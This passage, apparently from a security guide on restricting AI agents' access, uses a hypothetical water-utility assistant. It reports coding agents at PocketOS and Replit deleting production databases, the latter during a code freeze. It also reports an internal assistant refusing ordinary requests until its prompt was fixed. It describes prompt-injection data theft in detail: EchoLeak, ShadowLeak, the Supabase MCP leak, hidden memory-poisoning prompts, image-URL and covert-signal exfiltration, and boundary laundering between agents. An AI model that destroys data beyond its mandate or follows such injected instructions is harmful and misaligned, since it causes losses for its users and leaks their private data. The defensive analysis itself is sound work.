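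Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about why the token was so powerful. Crane says Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted, and that Railway gave no warning that a token made for managing domains could delete volumes. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, for a single workspace or project, but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the right choice obvious. A token limited to the staging environment would probably have prevented the deletion. But these narrower tokens are limited by where they work, and Railway doesn't describe one that can only manage domains.

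At first, Crane could restore only a three-month-old backup, because the deletion seemed to have removed the newer ones too. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, and the company has now extended the delay to its API.

The agent was operating under written rules at the time. When Crane asked for an explanation, it quoted one against running destructive commands in git, a program for managing versions of code, unless the user requested them. An agent's explanation is more generated text, so it isn't reliable evidence of why the agent acted. The quoted rule also didn't literally cover a request to a hosting provider. Written rules often have such gaps because their author has to foresee the different ways an agent could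 cause damage.

A clearer instruction might not have been enough. Fortune (2025) reported that a coding agent from Replit deleted a user's database during a "code and action freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing. That agent already had write access, so it didn't need to find a token.

### Removing what the agent should not use

A stronger tool or credential that would let an agent do serious harm should be kept out of the agent's environment. Discouraging the agent from using it makes misuse less likely, but removing it means that neither a failed tool nor an injected instruction can lead the agent to use it. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents handle authorisation, supports a similar division, in which software enforces every refusal that a program can check and training improves the model's judgement on the rest.

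Restricting an agent's tools may reduce how much work it finishes. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under security policies such as limited credentials, restricted networks and read-only files, and found that the effect on performance and cost varied by model. Developers should therefore measure the effect on their own agent. If the agent occasionally needs a stronger tool, someone can grant it for that task.

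Adding a safer way for agents to access a system doesn't remove the older ways. Railway's MCP server uses short-lived tokens that the customer limits to chosen projects, and it doesn't store them on disk. Abdelwahab writes that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. But an agent that finds an account-wide token can still bypass the server, just as the agent at PocketOS bypassed Railway's website.

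Reviewers can test whether an agent needs a tool by removing it. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a method for coding agents that runs a task with every requested permission, then again from the same starting files with one permission missing. If the result passes the same tests both times, the task didn't need that permission. Reviewers should repeat both versions several times, because an agent may take a different path on each run. They should also include the rare tasks that the permission may have been added for.

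Finding stray credentials requires looking beyond the agent's configuration. *Coding Agent Sandboxes Don't Solve Credential Authorization*, an article from the access-control vendor Permit.io, warns that many teams consider only the credentials they deliberately gave the agent. It lists several other sources of authority that teams can overlook. The table combines these with the documents that an agent reads.

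| Where to look | How to check |
|---|---|
| Files and their earlier versions | Run a secret scanner, which searches for strings that look like keys, from the agent's account |
| Environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts | List them from inside the agent's sandbox |
| Command-line tools that someone has logged in to | Ask each tool which account it is using |
| Browser sessions | Open the agent's browser and see which sites accept it without a password |
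| Automated build systems | Check which tokens their jobs receive and whether the agent can edit a job |
| MCP servers | Find out which account each one uses |
| Email, manuals and repair records | Search for words such as "password" and "login" |

Logged-in tools and browsers are easy to miss because the agent can use them without seeing a password. Scanners also miss passwords given in ordinary sentences, though a language model would recognise them. For example, a contractor's report on installing pump 4 at the invented utility might mention that the remote-support login is the pump's name followed by the year.

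When the search finds a credential, the reviewer should have the owner cancel it and issue a new one with narrower permissions, stored where the agent can't read it. Deleting the file isn't enough, since copies may remain in backups, email or the agent's logs. The owner should also check with the issuing service what the credential permits, because its name or original purpose may be misleading, as with Crane's token.

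The reviewer can then try to provoke the behaviour in a test copy of the system, for example by making an ordinary tool fail repeatedly while leaving a decoy token in a nearby file. The decoy gives no access but raises an alarm if anyone uses it. If the hypothetical assistant's search of the repair records fails and the alarm sounds, the reviewer knows that the assistant will look for another way in and that its sandbox lets it try one.

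## What an agent with only read access can still do

Suppose the invented utility's developers have removed every tool that writes, given the assistant a read-only database role and revoked the stray passwords. The assistant can no longer move a valve or edit a repair record. It could still disclose information to outsiders, show engineers records they aren't allowed to see, or pass an attacker's text to a person or program that acts on it.

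### A web request is also a message

To fetch a web page, a program sends the page's address to a server. The address can also contain other information. When someone searches a shop's website for pump seals, for example, the address usually includes those words. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request. An attacker who runs a website can therefore collect data by getting an agent to request an address that contains it, even if no page exists at that address.

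The HTTP standard still classes this request as safe because the agent doesn't ask the server to change anything. If the hypothetical assistant requested a web address ending in a pumping station's alarm code, the request wouldn't affect any pump, but the website's owner would have the code.

An agent can leak data this way without having a web tool. Microsoft (2025) describes four routes that an injected instruction might use:

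- *An image.* The agent's answer includes an image stored on the attacker's server, with the data in the image's address. The program that displays the answer requests the image automatically.
- *A link.* The data is in the address of a link, and the user clicks it.
- *A tool call.* The agent uses a tool whose results outsiders can see, such as one that writes to a public code repository.
- *A covert signal.* An outsider can observe whether the agent used a certain tool, so each use or non-use can convey a yes or a no.

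When an answer contains an image or link, the agent only writes the answer, and the user's own software sends the request. A reviewer therefore has to examine the program that displays the answers as well as the list of tools.

Security researchers have known about the image route for years. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, recounts how the blogger reported it to OpenAI in early 2023 and found little interest in a fix. Microsoft's Bing Chat had the same problem, and Microsoft restricted image loading in May 2023.

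### EchoLeak and ShadowLeak

In January 2025, Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email and files. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Copilot couldn't send email on its own, but an outsider could email hidden instructions to an employee. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a later question, the instructions could make it put confidential details into the address of an image. The employee's software then requested the image without the employee clicking anything, which sent the details out.

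Copilot had a filter for injected instructions, a rule that removed outside links from answers, and a list of sites from which images could load. EchoLeak got past all three, including the list, which it bypassed by sending the image request through a Microsoft service that was on it.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to do anything, and disclosed it in June. It knew of no attacks on customers. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database listed it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In October, Microsoft fixed another flaw that let outsiders obtain information from Copilot. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists that flaw at 9.3 too.

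The security company Radware found a flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's deep research agent, which reads many sources and writes a report. If a user had connected the agent to Gmail, an email with hidden instructions could make it collect personal data from the inbox and include it in a web request. Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August, according to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack*. Radware demonstrated the attack but didn't report any victims.

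OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a 2025 email attack on deep research that was probably this one. In testing, with a user request that suited it, the attack worked 50% of the time. The email looked like ordinary office correspondence about a restructuring, and it told the assistant it was authorised to submit an employee's details to a "compliance validation system". OpenAI argues that filters usually miss such emails because recognising one is like recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

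ShadowLeak would also have been hard to notice. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not have appeared in the user's browser or the employer's logs. If the invented utility used a cloud-based agent like this, its firewall couldn't record where the agent sent data. A reviewer should ask the provider for a log of every address the agent requests, and treat the route as unmonitored if there isn't one.

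### Three conditions for data theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and has some way to send data out. Copilot and deep research both met all three conditions.

Removing any one of these conditions prevents this kind of theft. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without untrusted content the attacker can't instruct the agent, and without a way to send data out the agent can't pass it to the attacker. The table applies the conditions to parts of the hypothetical assistant as its developers proposed it.

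| Part of the assistant | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read historian | Yes | No | No |
| Read mailbox | Yes | Yes | No |
| Query asset database | Yes | Yes, in contractors' reports | No |
| Fetch web page | No | Yes | Yes |
| Answers that show outside images or links | No | No | Yes |

*Read mailbox* and *fetch web page* together meet all three conditions, although neither changes anything at the utility. Someone sorting tools one at a time would miss this. Model Context Protocol cites a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, a server for reading calendars and a tool for running code.

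Willison distrusts products that claim to detect, for example, 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep sending different emails until one gets through. OpenAI is more optimistic about training and says that most of the attacks it knows of fail because ChatGPT refuses. But it also checks outgoing requests in case the model follows an injected instruction. Training can reduce the number of successful injections, but even a successful one can't steal the data if one of the conditions for theft is missing.

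### What Supabase's read-only mode removes

Supabase hosts PostgreSQL databases and provides an MCP server for them. In 2025, security researchers at General Analysis showed how an attacker could use the server to steal data. Willison recounts their scenario in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer asks the coding agent Cursor to list the latest support tickets. One ticket, written by an attacker, tells the agent to read a private table of access tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. The agent does so, and the attacker reads the message.

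The database had row-level security, a PostgreSQL feature that limits which rows each account can see, but the agent's account was exempt. Supabase later objected that MCP doesn't bypass row-level security, which is true in general, but conceded that the server in this case had higher privileges.

One server met all three conditions, because its database held both the private tokens and the attacker's ticket, and the agent could leak the tokens by writing to the ticket. In read-only mode, Supabase runs the agent's queries as a read-only database user and disables eleven other tools that make changes. PostgreSQL then rejects the message that would leak the tokens.

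The agent can still read the tokens and the attacker's instructions. Read-only mode prevents this theft only as long as the session has no other way to send data out, such as a tool the developer has installed to fetch web pages, or Cursor displaying images from outside addresses.

A separate setting limits the server to one project. Without it, a read-only agent can read every project in the account, so the setting reduces how much data an attacker could steal.

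Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) names prompt injection as the main concern even in read-only mode. The company had tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model and using other models to spot dangerous content. Both measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Supabase said no customer had reported a leak through MCP, and advised developers to connect agents only to test databases or anonymised data.

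This advice removes most of the private data, but a developer investigating one customer's failed payment may need that customer's actual records. Supabase also acknowledges that many people who build software with AI have no separate test database and work directly on the live one.

### Reading more than the user may see

An agent can disclose confidential records even when no one is attacking it. The software consultancy Evil Martians has an internal assistant, Ocean, that answers employees' questions by writing SQL queries. *Access control for AI agents on Rails* (Platonov and Turner, 2026) explains that the first version accepted any single SELECT statement and rejected commands that changed data. This seemed enough because most of the data was already visible to the whole company.

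Then the company moved its peer reviews into the same database, and its chief executive asked whether Ocean could reveal them. The developers tested this on demonstration data by asking for all active reviews, including scores and comments. The read-only check worked correctly, but it didn't stop Ocean from returning the reviews and adding an unrequested column naming the reviewers.

Ocean queried the database with the application's permissions, which were wider than those of the employee asking. Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program with high privileges uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. The company's ordinary screens checked what each employee could see, but Ocean bypassed those checks by querying the database directly.

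The developers considered replacing SQL with many narrow tools, but employees kept asking questions that no such tool would cover. They chose a compromise instead:

1. Each table needs a written rule before Ocean can read it at all, so a new table is closed by default.
2. The rule specifies which rows the current user may see and which columns Ocean may show. For peer reviews, a user sees only the reviews assigned to them, without scores or comments.
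3. Ocean can use free-form SQL only on tables that are fully open to everyone.
4. For the rest, it uses a simpler tool that applies the rule and allows only basic filters and sorting.

Ocean now needs several calls to answer some questions that used to take one query. It also became too cautious, and refused a request for "all reviews in the company" until the developers changed its prompt to explain that "all" meant all that the user could see. One default is also risky, because Ocean can show every column of a table if a developer writes a rule for the table but omits the list of columns.

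If everyone's questions at the invented utility go through one account, a read-only role on the asset database has the same limitation as Ocean's first version. An apprentice could ask who has been off sick and get an answer from the personnel records. A reviewer can test for this as Evil Martians did, by putting a made-up secret in a restricted table, logging in as an ordinary user and asking for it. The reviewer should search the tool results as well as the final answer, because a secret that has reached the prompt may appear in a later answer.

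### Carrying hostile text to where it is obeyed

An agent can also do harm by repeating what it reads. Microsoft found companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking a button sent the person's AI assistant instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. An assistant with a memory could then give biased advice in later conversations. Microsoft counted more than 50 of these hidden prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

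Strictly speaking, saving the memory is a write. But hostile text can do damage even when an agent only reads records and writes answers, because people and other agents act on those answers. For example, the contractor's report on pump 4 might contain a hidden sentence telling AI assistants to describe the bearings as sound. If the hypothetical assistant repeats this, an engineer might postpone the repair. Or a second agent, which can open work orders, might read the assistant's summary and follow an instruction that the assistant copied from the report.

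A reviewer can detect some of this by asking the agent the same question with and without the suspect document and comparing the answers. Linking each claim in an answer to its source record also helps, because an engineer can then see that the statement about the bearings came from the contractor who fitted them.

### Bell-LaPadula and Biba

Computer scientists worked out rules for both problems, disclosure and contamination, in the 1970s. Bell and LaPadula's *Secure Computer Systems* (1973) laid the foundations of a model that protects secrecy. Ken Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) proposed models that protect integrity, meaning that data stays correct and trustworthy. Both approaches assign levels to programs and data.

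Take two levels of secrecy at the invented utility, with alarm codes at the confidential level and the public website at the lower one. The Bell-LaPadula model has two main rules:

- *No read up.* A program with only public clearance can't read the alarm codes.
- *No write down.* A program with confidential clearance can read the codes but can't write to the website.

The rule on reading is not enough by itself because it doesn't cover writes (Portland State University lecture slides, 2008). A program cleared to read the codes could copy them to the website, by mistake or because an attacker had taken it over.

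Now take two levels of trust, with the pumps' set points at the trusted level and emails from strangers at the untrusted one. Biba's best-known policy, strict integrity, reverses both rules:

- *No write up.* A program that handles strangers' email can't change a set point.
- *No read down.* A program that changes set points can't read strangers' email, because false information might mislead it.

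| Action | Bell-LaPadula, by secrecy | Biba, by trust |
|---|---|---|
| High-level program reads low-level data | Allowed | Forbidden |
| High-level program writes low-level data | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Low-level program reads high-level data | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Low-level program writes high-level data | Allowed | Forbidden |

Bell-LaPadula allows information to flow only up to more secret places, and Biba allows it to flow only down to less trusted ones. If a utility treated its plant network as the most secret and most trusted, and applied both models strictly, no data could pass between the plant and the office in either direction.

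A plant's one-way gateway follows the Biba model. It protects the pumps by letting readings out to the less trusted office and letting nothing back in. Organisations that mainly protect secrets install the same device the other way round, so that outside information can enter and nothing can leave. If an agent handles confidential data, the harm may come from data leaving, so a designer who copies the plant's arrangement without reversing it will block what comes in instead of what goes out. At the invented utility, the gateway doesn't stop the assistant from sending the replica's readings to an outsider. Those readings may also help an attacker. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, agents that could write to a controller did more damage when they had a detailed view of the process.

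When both models apply, an agent that has read confidential records may write only to places that are equally confidential. If it has also read strangers' email, those places must also be ones that nobody treats as trusted. Few places meet both conditions. One is a draft answer on the screen of an engineer who is cleared to see the records and knows to check the draft.

Purdue University's *Access Control* notes that a program can't leak a secret without reading it, but can introduce bad data without reading anything. A designer can therefore protect a secret completely by keeping it away from the agent, but protecting the set points requires controlling every program that can write them.

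Few organisations could run an agent under the strict rules, because an agent's usefulness comes from combining private records with outside information. Biba also proposed a more flexible policy, the low-water mark, in which a program may read anything but its trust level drops to that of the least trusted data it has read. Young writes in *Foundations of Computer Security* that this policy had little lasting influence. It does resemble some recent designs that track data as an agent passes it between tools.

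### Cached pages and Lockdown Mode

Giving an agent stored copies of web pages is one way to prevent it from leaking data. Its requests go to the organisation or provider that stores the copies, so the agent gets a page's content without the website's owner seeing the address it requested.

Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, limits web browsing to cached content, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting for organisations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed the setting and noted that it restricts one of his three conditions, the ability to send data out.

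In return, users lose deep research and agent mode, and ChatGPT can't download files for analysis, according to OpenAI's documentation, *Lockdown Mode*. Search results may be out of date or missing, and ordinary answers may not show images. OpenAI recommends the setting for people who handle sensitive data and says most users don't need it.

The documentation is also clear about what remains. Injected instructions can still arrive in a cached page or an uploaded file and make an answer wrong. The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex. On accounts that an organisation manages, connected apps stay available unless an administrator restricts them, and OpenAI ranks their risks roughly as follows:

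| Type of action | OpenAI's view |
|---|---|
| Reading from a trusted app | Medium risk: it makes no changes, but may supply data worth stealing |
| Writing to a trusted app where only trusted people can see the result | Medium risk, but higher than reading |
| Writing to a trusted app where outsiders might see the result | High risk, not recommended |
| Reading from or writing to an untrusted app | High risk, not recommended |

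The last row ranks reading from an untrusted app as no safer than writing to it. This makes sense, because the app's operator receives every search term the agent sends. For writes to trusted apps, the ranking depends on who can see the result, which the four MCP annotations don't record.

Users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. This helps when someone needs a live page, but a reviewer should check whether staff routinely turn it off for conversations that contain confidential data.

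### Restricted destinations

An agent that needs live pages can be limited to a list of trusted sites. But many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses, and OpenAI warns that an attacker can exploit this if the check covers only the first address. EchoLeak used a trusted service in a similar way. A short list blocks pages that people need, and adding sites gives an attacker more such services to try. Frequent warnings may also teach users to click through without reading them.

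OpenAI instead checks the exact address. A separate program explores the public web, as a search engine does, without access to anyone's conversations. If it has already recorded an address, the agent may fetch that page automatically. An address containing a user's alarm code almost certainly won't be in the record, because that address didn't exist before the conversation. When an address isn't in the record, ChatGPT looks for another source or shows the user a warning.

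This protects well against data being leaked in a web address, though a determined attacker might still learn something from which of several public pages the agent requests. It doesn't make the pages trustworthy. New pages and private links will also trigger warnings, and a small organisation would struggle to maintain such a record itself.

Microsoft also applies fixed rules to images and links, blocking some kinds of images and untrusted links in its assistants' output whatever the model generates. It distinguishes such deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack method will fail, from probabilistic ones such as filters, which only make an attack less likely to succeed. The guarantee covers only the methods that someone has thought to block.

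### Limiting what the agent can read

If an agent can read only what its user may see, it can't do what Ocean did. But that limit alone wouldn't have prevented EchoLeak. Copilot had the employee's permissions, and an employee's mailbox and files contain plenty that an outsider would want. Protecting against theft requires narrowing the agent's access further, to what the task needs.

Microsoft lets organisations label sensitive files and prevent Copilot from summarising those with certain labels. Labels take work to maintain, and unlabelled files get no protection. The restrictions will also prevent Copilot from helping employees with some of the documents they use most. In its guidance on prompt injection, Microsoft also recommends giving agents short-lived privileges and removing them after each use.

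The developers of the hypothetical assistant could combine these remedies. They could remove *fetch web page* and rely on the stored library of pump manuals, though a manufacturer's recall notice might not be there until someone adds it. They could block outside images on the screen that displays answers, and show links as plain text with the full address. Each query could run with the permissions of the engineer who asked. An engineer who needs a live web search could use a separate session with no access to the mailbox, repair records or plant data, but they would have to compare the results by hand.

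To test the arrangement, a reviewer could put a made-up alarm code in a test repair record and write a test email telling the assistant to send the code to a website that the utility controls. If the code appears in the website's log, the data has a way out, and the address in the log may help identify it. If the code doesn't appear, the reviewer should check whether the assistant tried to send it. An attempt blocked by the network is good evidence that the restriction works, but a refusal by the model shows only that it resisted that particular email.

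## Finding write access that arises from chains of tools and agents

Suppose the invented utility's developers remove only *set pump speed* and *run script* from the original list of ten tools. None of the remaining eight sends a command to a pump, but the assistant may still be able to change how a pump runs, because other programs act on what the assistant writes.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an early case of this problem. A compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The directory also held the billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and when a user gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it.

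The user had no permission to change the billing file, and the compiler needed its own permission to write the statistics. The compiler damaged the billing file because it used its own permission to write to a file the user had named, and the operating system checked only whether the compiler could write there. Hardy's remedy was a capability, a token that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler.

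An agent easily becomes a confused deputy, because any text it reads may redirect it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions are authorised, so security teams also have to verify on whose behalf the agent acts.

Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two separate graphs. One records who gave authority to whom, and the other records where information came from and where it can go. A review that covers only permissions will miss a contractor who emails the invented utility, because he doesn't appear in the authority graph, even though his text can travel far through the information graph.

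### Drawing the graph

A reviewer can look for such routes in three steps:

1. Draw a node for every tool, store, program and agent, and for every person who acts on what they produce.
2. Draw an arrow from A to B wherever B acts on something that A produces.
3. Mark the agent. Then mark every node that an arrow from a marked node leads to, and repeat until a round adds nothing.

Let R(n) be the set of marked nodes after n rounds. Then R(n+1) is R(n) plus every node v with an arrow u → v from some u in R(n). The process stops because the number of nodes is finite. The final set contains everything the agent might be able to change.

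Suppose the invented utility does have a program that imports the shared folder's files overnight, and that it updates the pump schedule. The SCADA server loads the schedule each morning over a separate connection, so the one-way gateway for the historian's data doesn't block it. Starting from the hypothetical assistant, one branch of the graph looks like this:

| Round | Newly marked | Reason for the arrow |
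|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Save note to shared folder* | The assistant can call it |
| 2 | Shared folder | The tool writes files there |
| 3 | Nightly import program | It reads every file in the folder |
| 4 | Pump schedule | The import program updates it |
| 5 | SCADA server | It loads the schedule |
| 6 | Pump 4's PLC | The server sends it start and stop commands |
| 7 | Pump 4 | The PLC drives it |

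The assistant therefore has a form of write access to pump 4, although no permission on its list mentions pumps. *Create work order* also gives it such access, through the technician who carries out the order.

Following the arrows backwards from the pump shows who else can influence it. They lead to the assistant, then to the mailbox it reads, and then to anyone who knows the mailbox's address. A contractor without an account at the utility might therefore be able to change when pump 4 runs.

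Finding the graph's arrows takes most of the work, because an agent's configuration lists its tools but not the programs that read what those tools write. For each store, a reviewer can list the accounts with read access, the scheduled jobs and any automatic email rules. The reviewer can then save a note containing a unique phrase in a test copy of the system and search the other systems for that phrase the next day. If it turns up somewhere unexpected, the graph is missing an arrow. An overnight test won't catch a job that runs once a month.

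The method overstates what the agent can do, because an arrow means only that one node affects another in some way. For example, if the import program accepted only start times between 22:00 and 05:00, a note could shift the pumping but couldn't move it into the day. In an office where everyone reads email, the method may mark nearly everything. Labeling each arrow with what can pass along it helps, as does starting with paths that end in machinery, money or an outside address.

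It can also miss a route that needs two things at once, such as a password in one document and a separate tool that can log in with it. A reviewer who knows about the password can add an arrow to whatever the password opens.

Once someone has drawn a dangerous path, they can look for the arrow whose removal would disrupt the least work. Here, the import program could read from a folder that the assistant can't write to. The assistant would keep its notes, but the planners would have to save their schedule files in the new folder.

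### Permissions combined across several agents

The graph is harder to draw when an organisation has dozens of agents. Parisel's *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes computing it from the agents' permissions. An arrow can run from one agent to another if the first can write to a resource that the second can read. If two agents can message each other directly, Parisel allows arrows both ways, because even an agent that is delegated a task sends back a reply.

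To keep the graph manageable, Parisel drops arrows whose "influence potential" falls below a threshold that the organisation chooses. For two agents that share a resource, the influence potential is the largest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. To calculate distance, the organisation is drawn as a tree, with the whole organisation at depth 0. If D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, the distance between them is 2^−(2D+1), multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 for sensitivity.

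Suppose a planning agent at the invented utility reads the shared folder in the office and the pump settings in the plant. Only the utility as a whole contains both, so D is 0 and the distance is at least 0.5. If the agent read only files from the maintenance department, which is at depth 2, the distance would be at most 0.0625. A threshold of 0.1 would keep the arrow in the first case and drop it in the second.

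Scoring by distance favours risks that cross departments, which a permission review by one department is likely to miss. But a hand-off between two agents at the same pumping station gets a low score, even if it ends at a pump. Parisel says the distance measures how far apart things are in the structure, not how severe an operation is, and leaves local hand-offs to ordinary controls. A utility could set the threshold to zero for paths that end in machinery. The paper illustrates the theory on a sample organisation and doesn't measure how many real problems the method finds.

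Parisel also looks for gatekeeping, in which an agent can approve someone else's access to sensitive data that the agent can't open. A list of what each agent can read and write wouldn't show this.

Calls by a single agent can combine in a similar way. One work order from the hypothetical assistant to take a pump out of service for an hour would probably be harmless. Six such orders for different pumps in the same hour could leave a district without water, but a check that examines one call at a time would approve all six. Surapani and colleagues call the missing control an aggregation bound and count it among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents. Here, the work-order system could refuse to take more than two pumps out of service at once. Such limits are easy to enforce once someone has identified the dangerous total, but nobody can list every harmful combination of calls in advance.

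### Meta's Rule of Two

A graph shows where the dangerous paths are, and several designs try to cut them. The simplest to apply is Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), under which an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but C also includes changing state, so the rule covers sabotage as well as leaks. An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. An agent may also switch properties during a session. For example, it could browse the internet first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

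Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and gives no test results for it. The rule is quick to apply, and it gives a reviewer a reason to refuse a combination of tools even if each tool seems safe. The hard part is assigning the letters. An assistant that reads email and saves notes seems to have only A and C. If a nightly import carries the notes to the pumps, the assistant also has B, access to a sensitive system. A reviewer should therefore draw the graph before counting the letters.

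The rule also covers only one agent's session at a time. An agent with A and C could read email and save summaries, and a second agent with B and C could read those summaries and open work orders. Each agent complies with the rule, but content from an email can still reach the second agent through the summaries.

### One agent reads and another acts

Splitting the work between two agents is a popular response to prompt injection, but an injected instruction can still reach the agent with write access. At the invented utility, a reading agent could open contractors' emails and have no other tools, while an acting agent could create work orders and never see an email. If the reading agent writes a summary for the acting agent, the summary can still carry an instruction from an email, and the acting agent receives it in the same place as a genuine request.

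Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). One queried a database, one sent messages, and an orchestrator passed work between them. Each agent fixed its plan before seeing the results of any tool, so an instruction in the database couldn't change the plan of the agent that read it. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The orchestrator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, along with an instruction that the researchers had planted in the database. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

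Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it crosses from one agent to another. They prove that it is possible in any hierarchy of two or more such agents if at least one tool returns untrusted data and users can request any combination of steps. Securing each agent separately is therefore not enough.

The split works better if the reading agent can return only values that ordinary software has checked. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) gives the example of an assistant that collects invoices. A separate model reads each file and returns only true or false, depending on whether the file is an invoice. Text in a malicious file can cause the file to be wrongly included, but it can't make the assistant do anything else.

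The reading agent at the invented utility could return only a pump number from 1 to 12 and one of three levels of urgency. That allows 36 messages, none of which names a new tool or an outside address. A contractor could still get pump 4 marked as urgent when it isn't. The acting agent also wouldn't receive details that don't fit this format, such as a warning that the pump's guard is missing.

Developers will be tempted to add a "comments" field for such details. Reviewers should look for one, because it reintroduces free text. Small values can also carry more information when combined. Twenty yes-or-no answers have 1,048,576 possible combinations, enough to encode any six-digit alarm code for someone who can see all the answers.

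### Fixing the plan before reading

Another approach is to have the agent choose its actions before it reads anything untrusted. In the plan-then-execute pattern, a model turns the user's request into a list of tool calls, which software then carries out. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example request "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". The plan has two steps, reading the calendar and emailing John. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says.

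*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) also recommends granting tools one step at a time. If a plan calculates a cost and then emails it, the email tool should be unavailable during the calculation. This restriction matters most when a model carries out the steps, since the model could otherwise act on instructions in text it reads along the way.

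A fixed plan fails when the right action depends on what the agent finds. If an engineer asks the hypothetical assistant to look into pump 4 and do whatever the latest report recommends, nobody can write the plan before reading the report. Some systems let the planner revise its plan after a failed step, which makes them more useful. But if the planner sees untrusted results while revising, an attacker can use them to influence the new plan.

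Even when an agent follows its plan, the effects may be harmful. If the plan is to summarise a report and save the summary in the shared folder, the agent makes only the intended calls, but the report's author can still influence what the import program reads that night.

### CaMeL

In the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. Its answers go into variables that the privileged model can refer to by name without seeing their contents.

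CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a record of where each value came from. It works roughly as follows:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. Where the program needs to extract something from a document, the quarantined model does so, and the interpreter stores the answer in a variable.
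4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Before each tool call, it checks the tags against a policy.

The tags resemble Hardy's capabilities because permission depends on both the particular value and the program using it. If the hypothetical assistant tried to email an alarm code to a contractor, the interpreter would block the call because the contractor wasn't among the alarm code's permitted readers.

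*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that in the original tests, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks, with comparable task performance. Those tests used models that are now old. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran newer models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. They also tested an extension, multi-CaMeL, in which one agent sends another an instruction and a separate set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so untrusted text can only be sent in the variables, which the receiving agent's planner can't see.

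The table shows how often attacks succeeded in 949 attempts per model and set-up.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When each agent ran with CaMeL, every attack that still succeeded used boundary laundering. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks without help, but the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the model's score as evidence of general immunity. CaMeL's protection depends much less on how well the model recognises an attack.

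The researchers found that agents completed fewer tasks with CaMeL and Multi-CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of maintenance questions about industrial equipment, much like those the hypothetical assistant answers. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two.

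Most of the failures happened because the need for another step became clear only after a tool returned its result. In some runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones instead. The plan continued with the error undetected, so an engineer could get a confident answer about the wrong pump.

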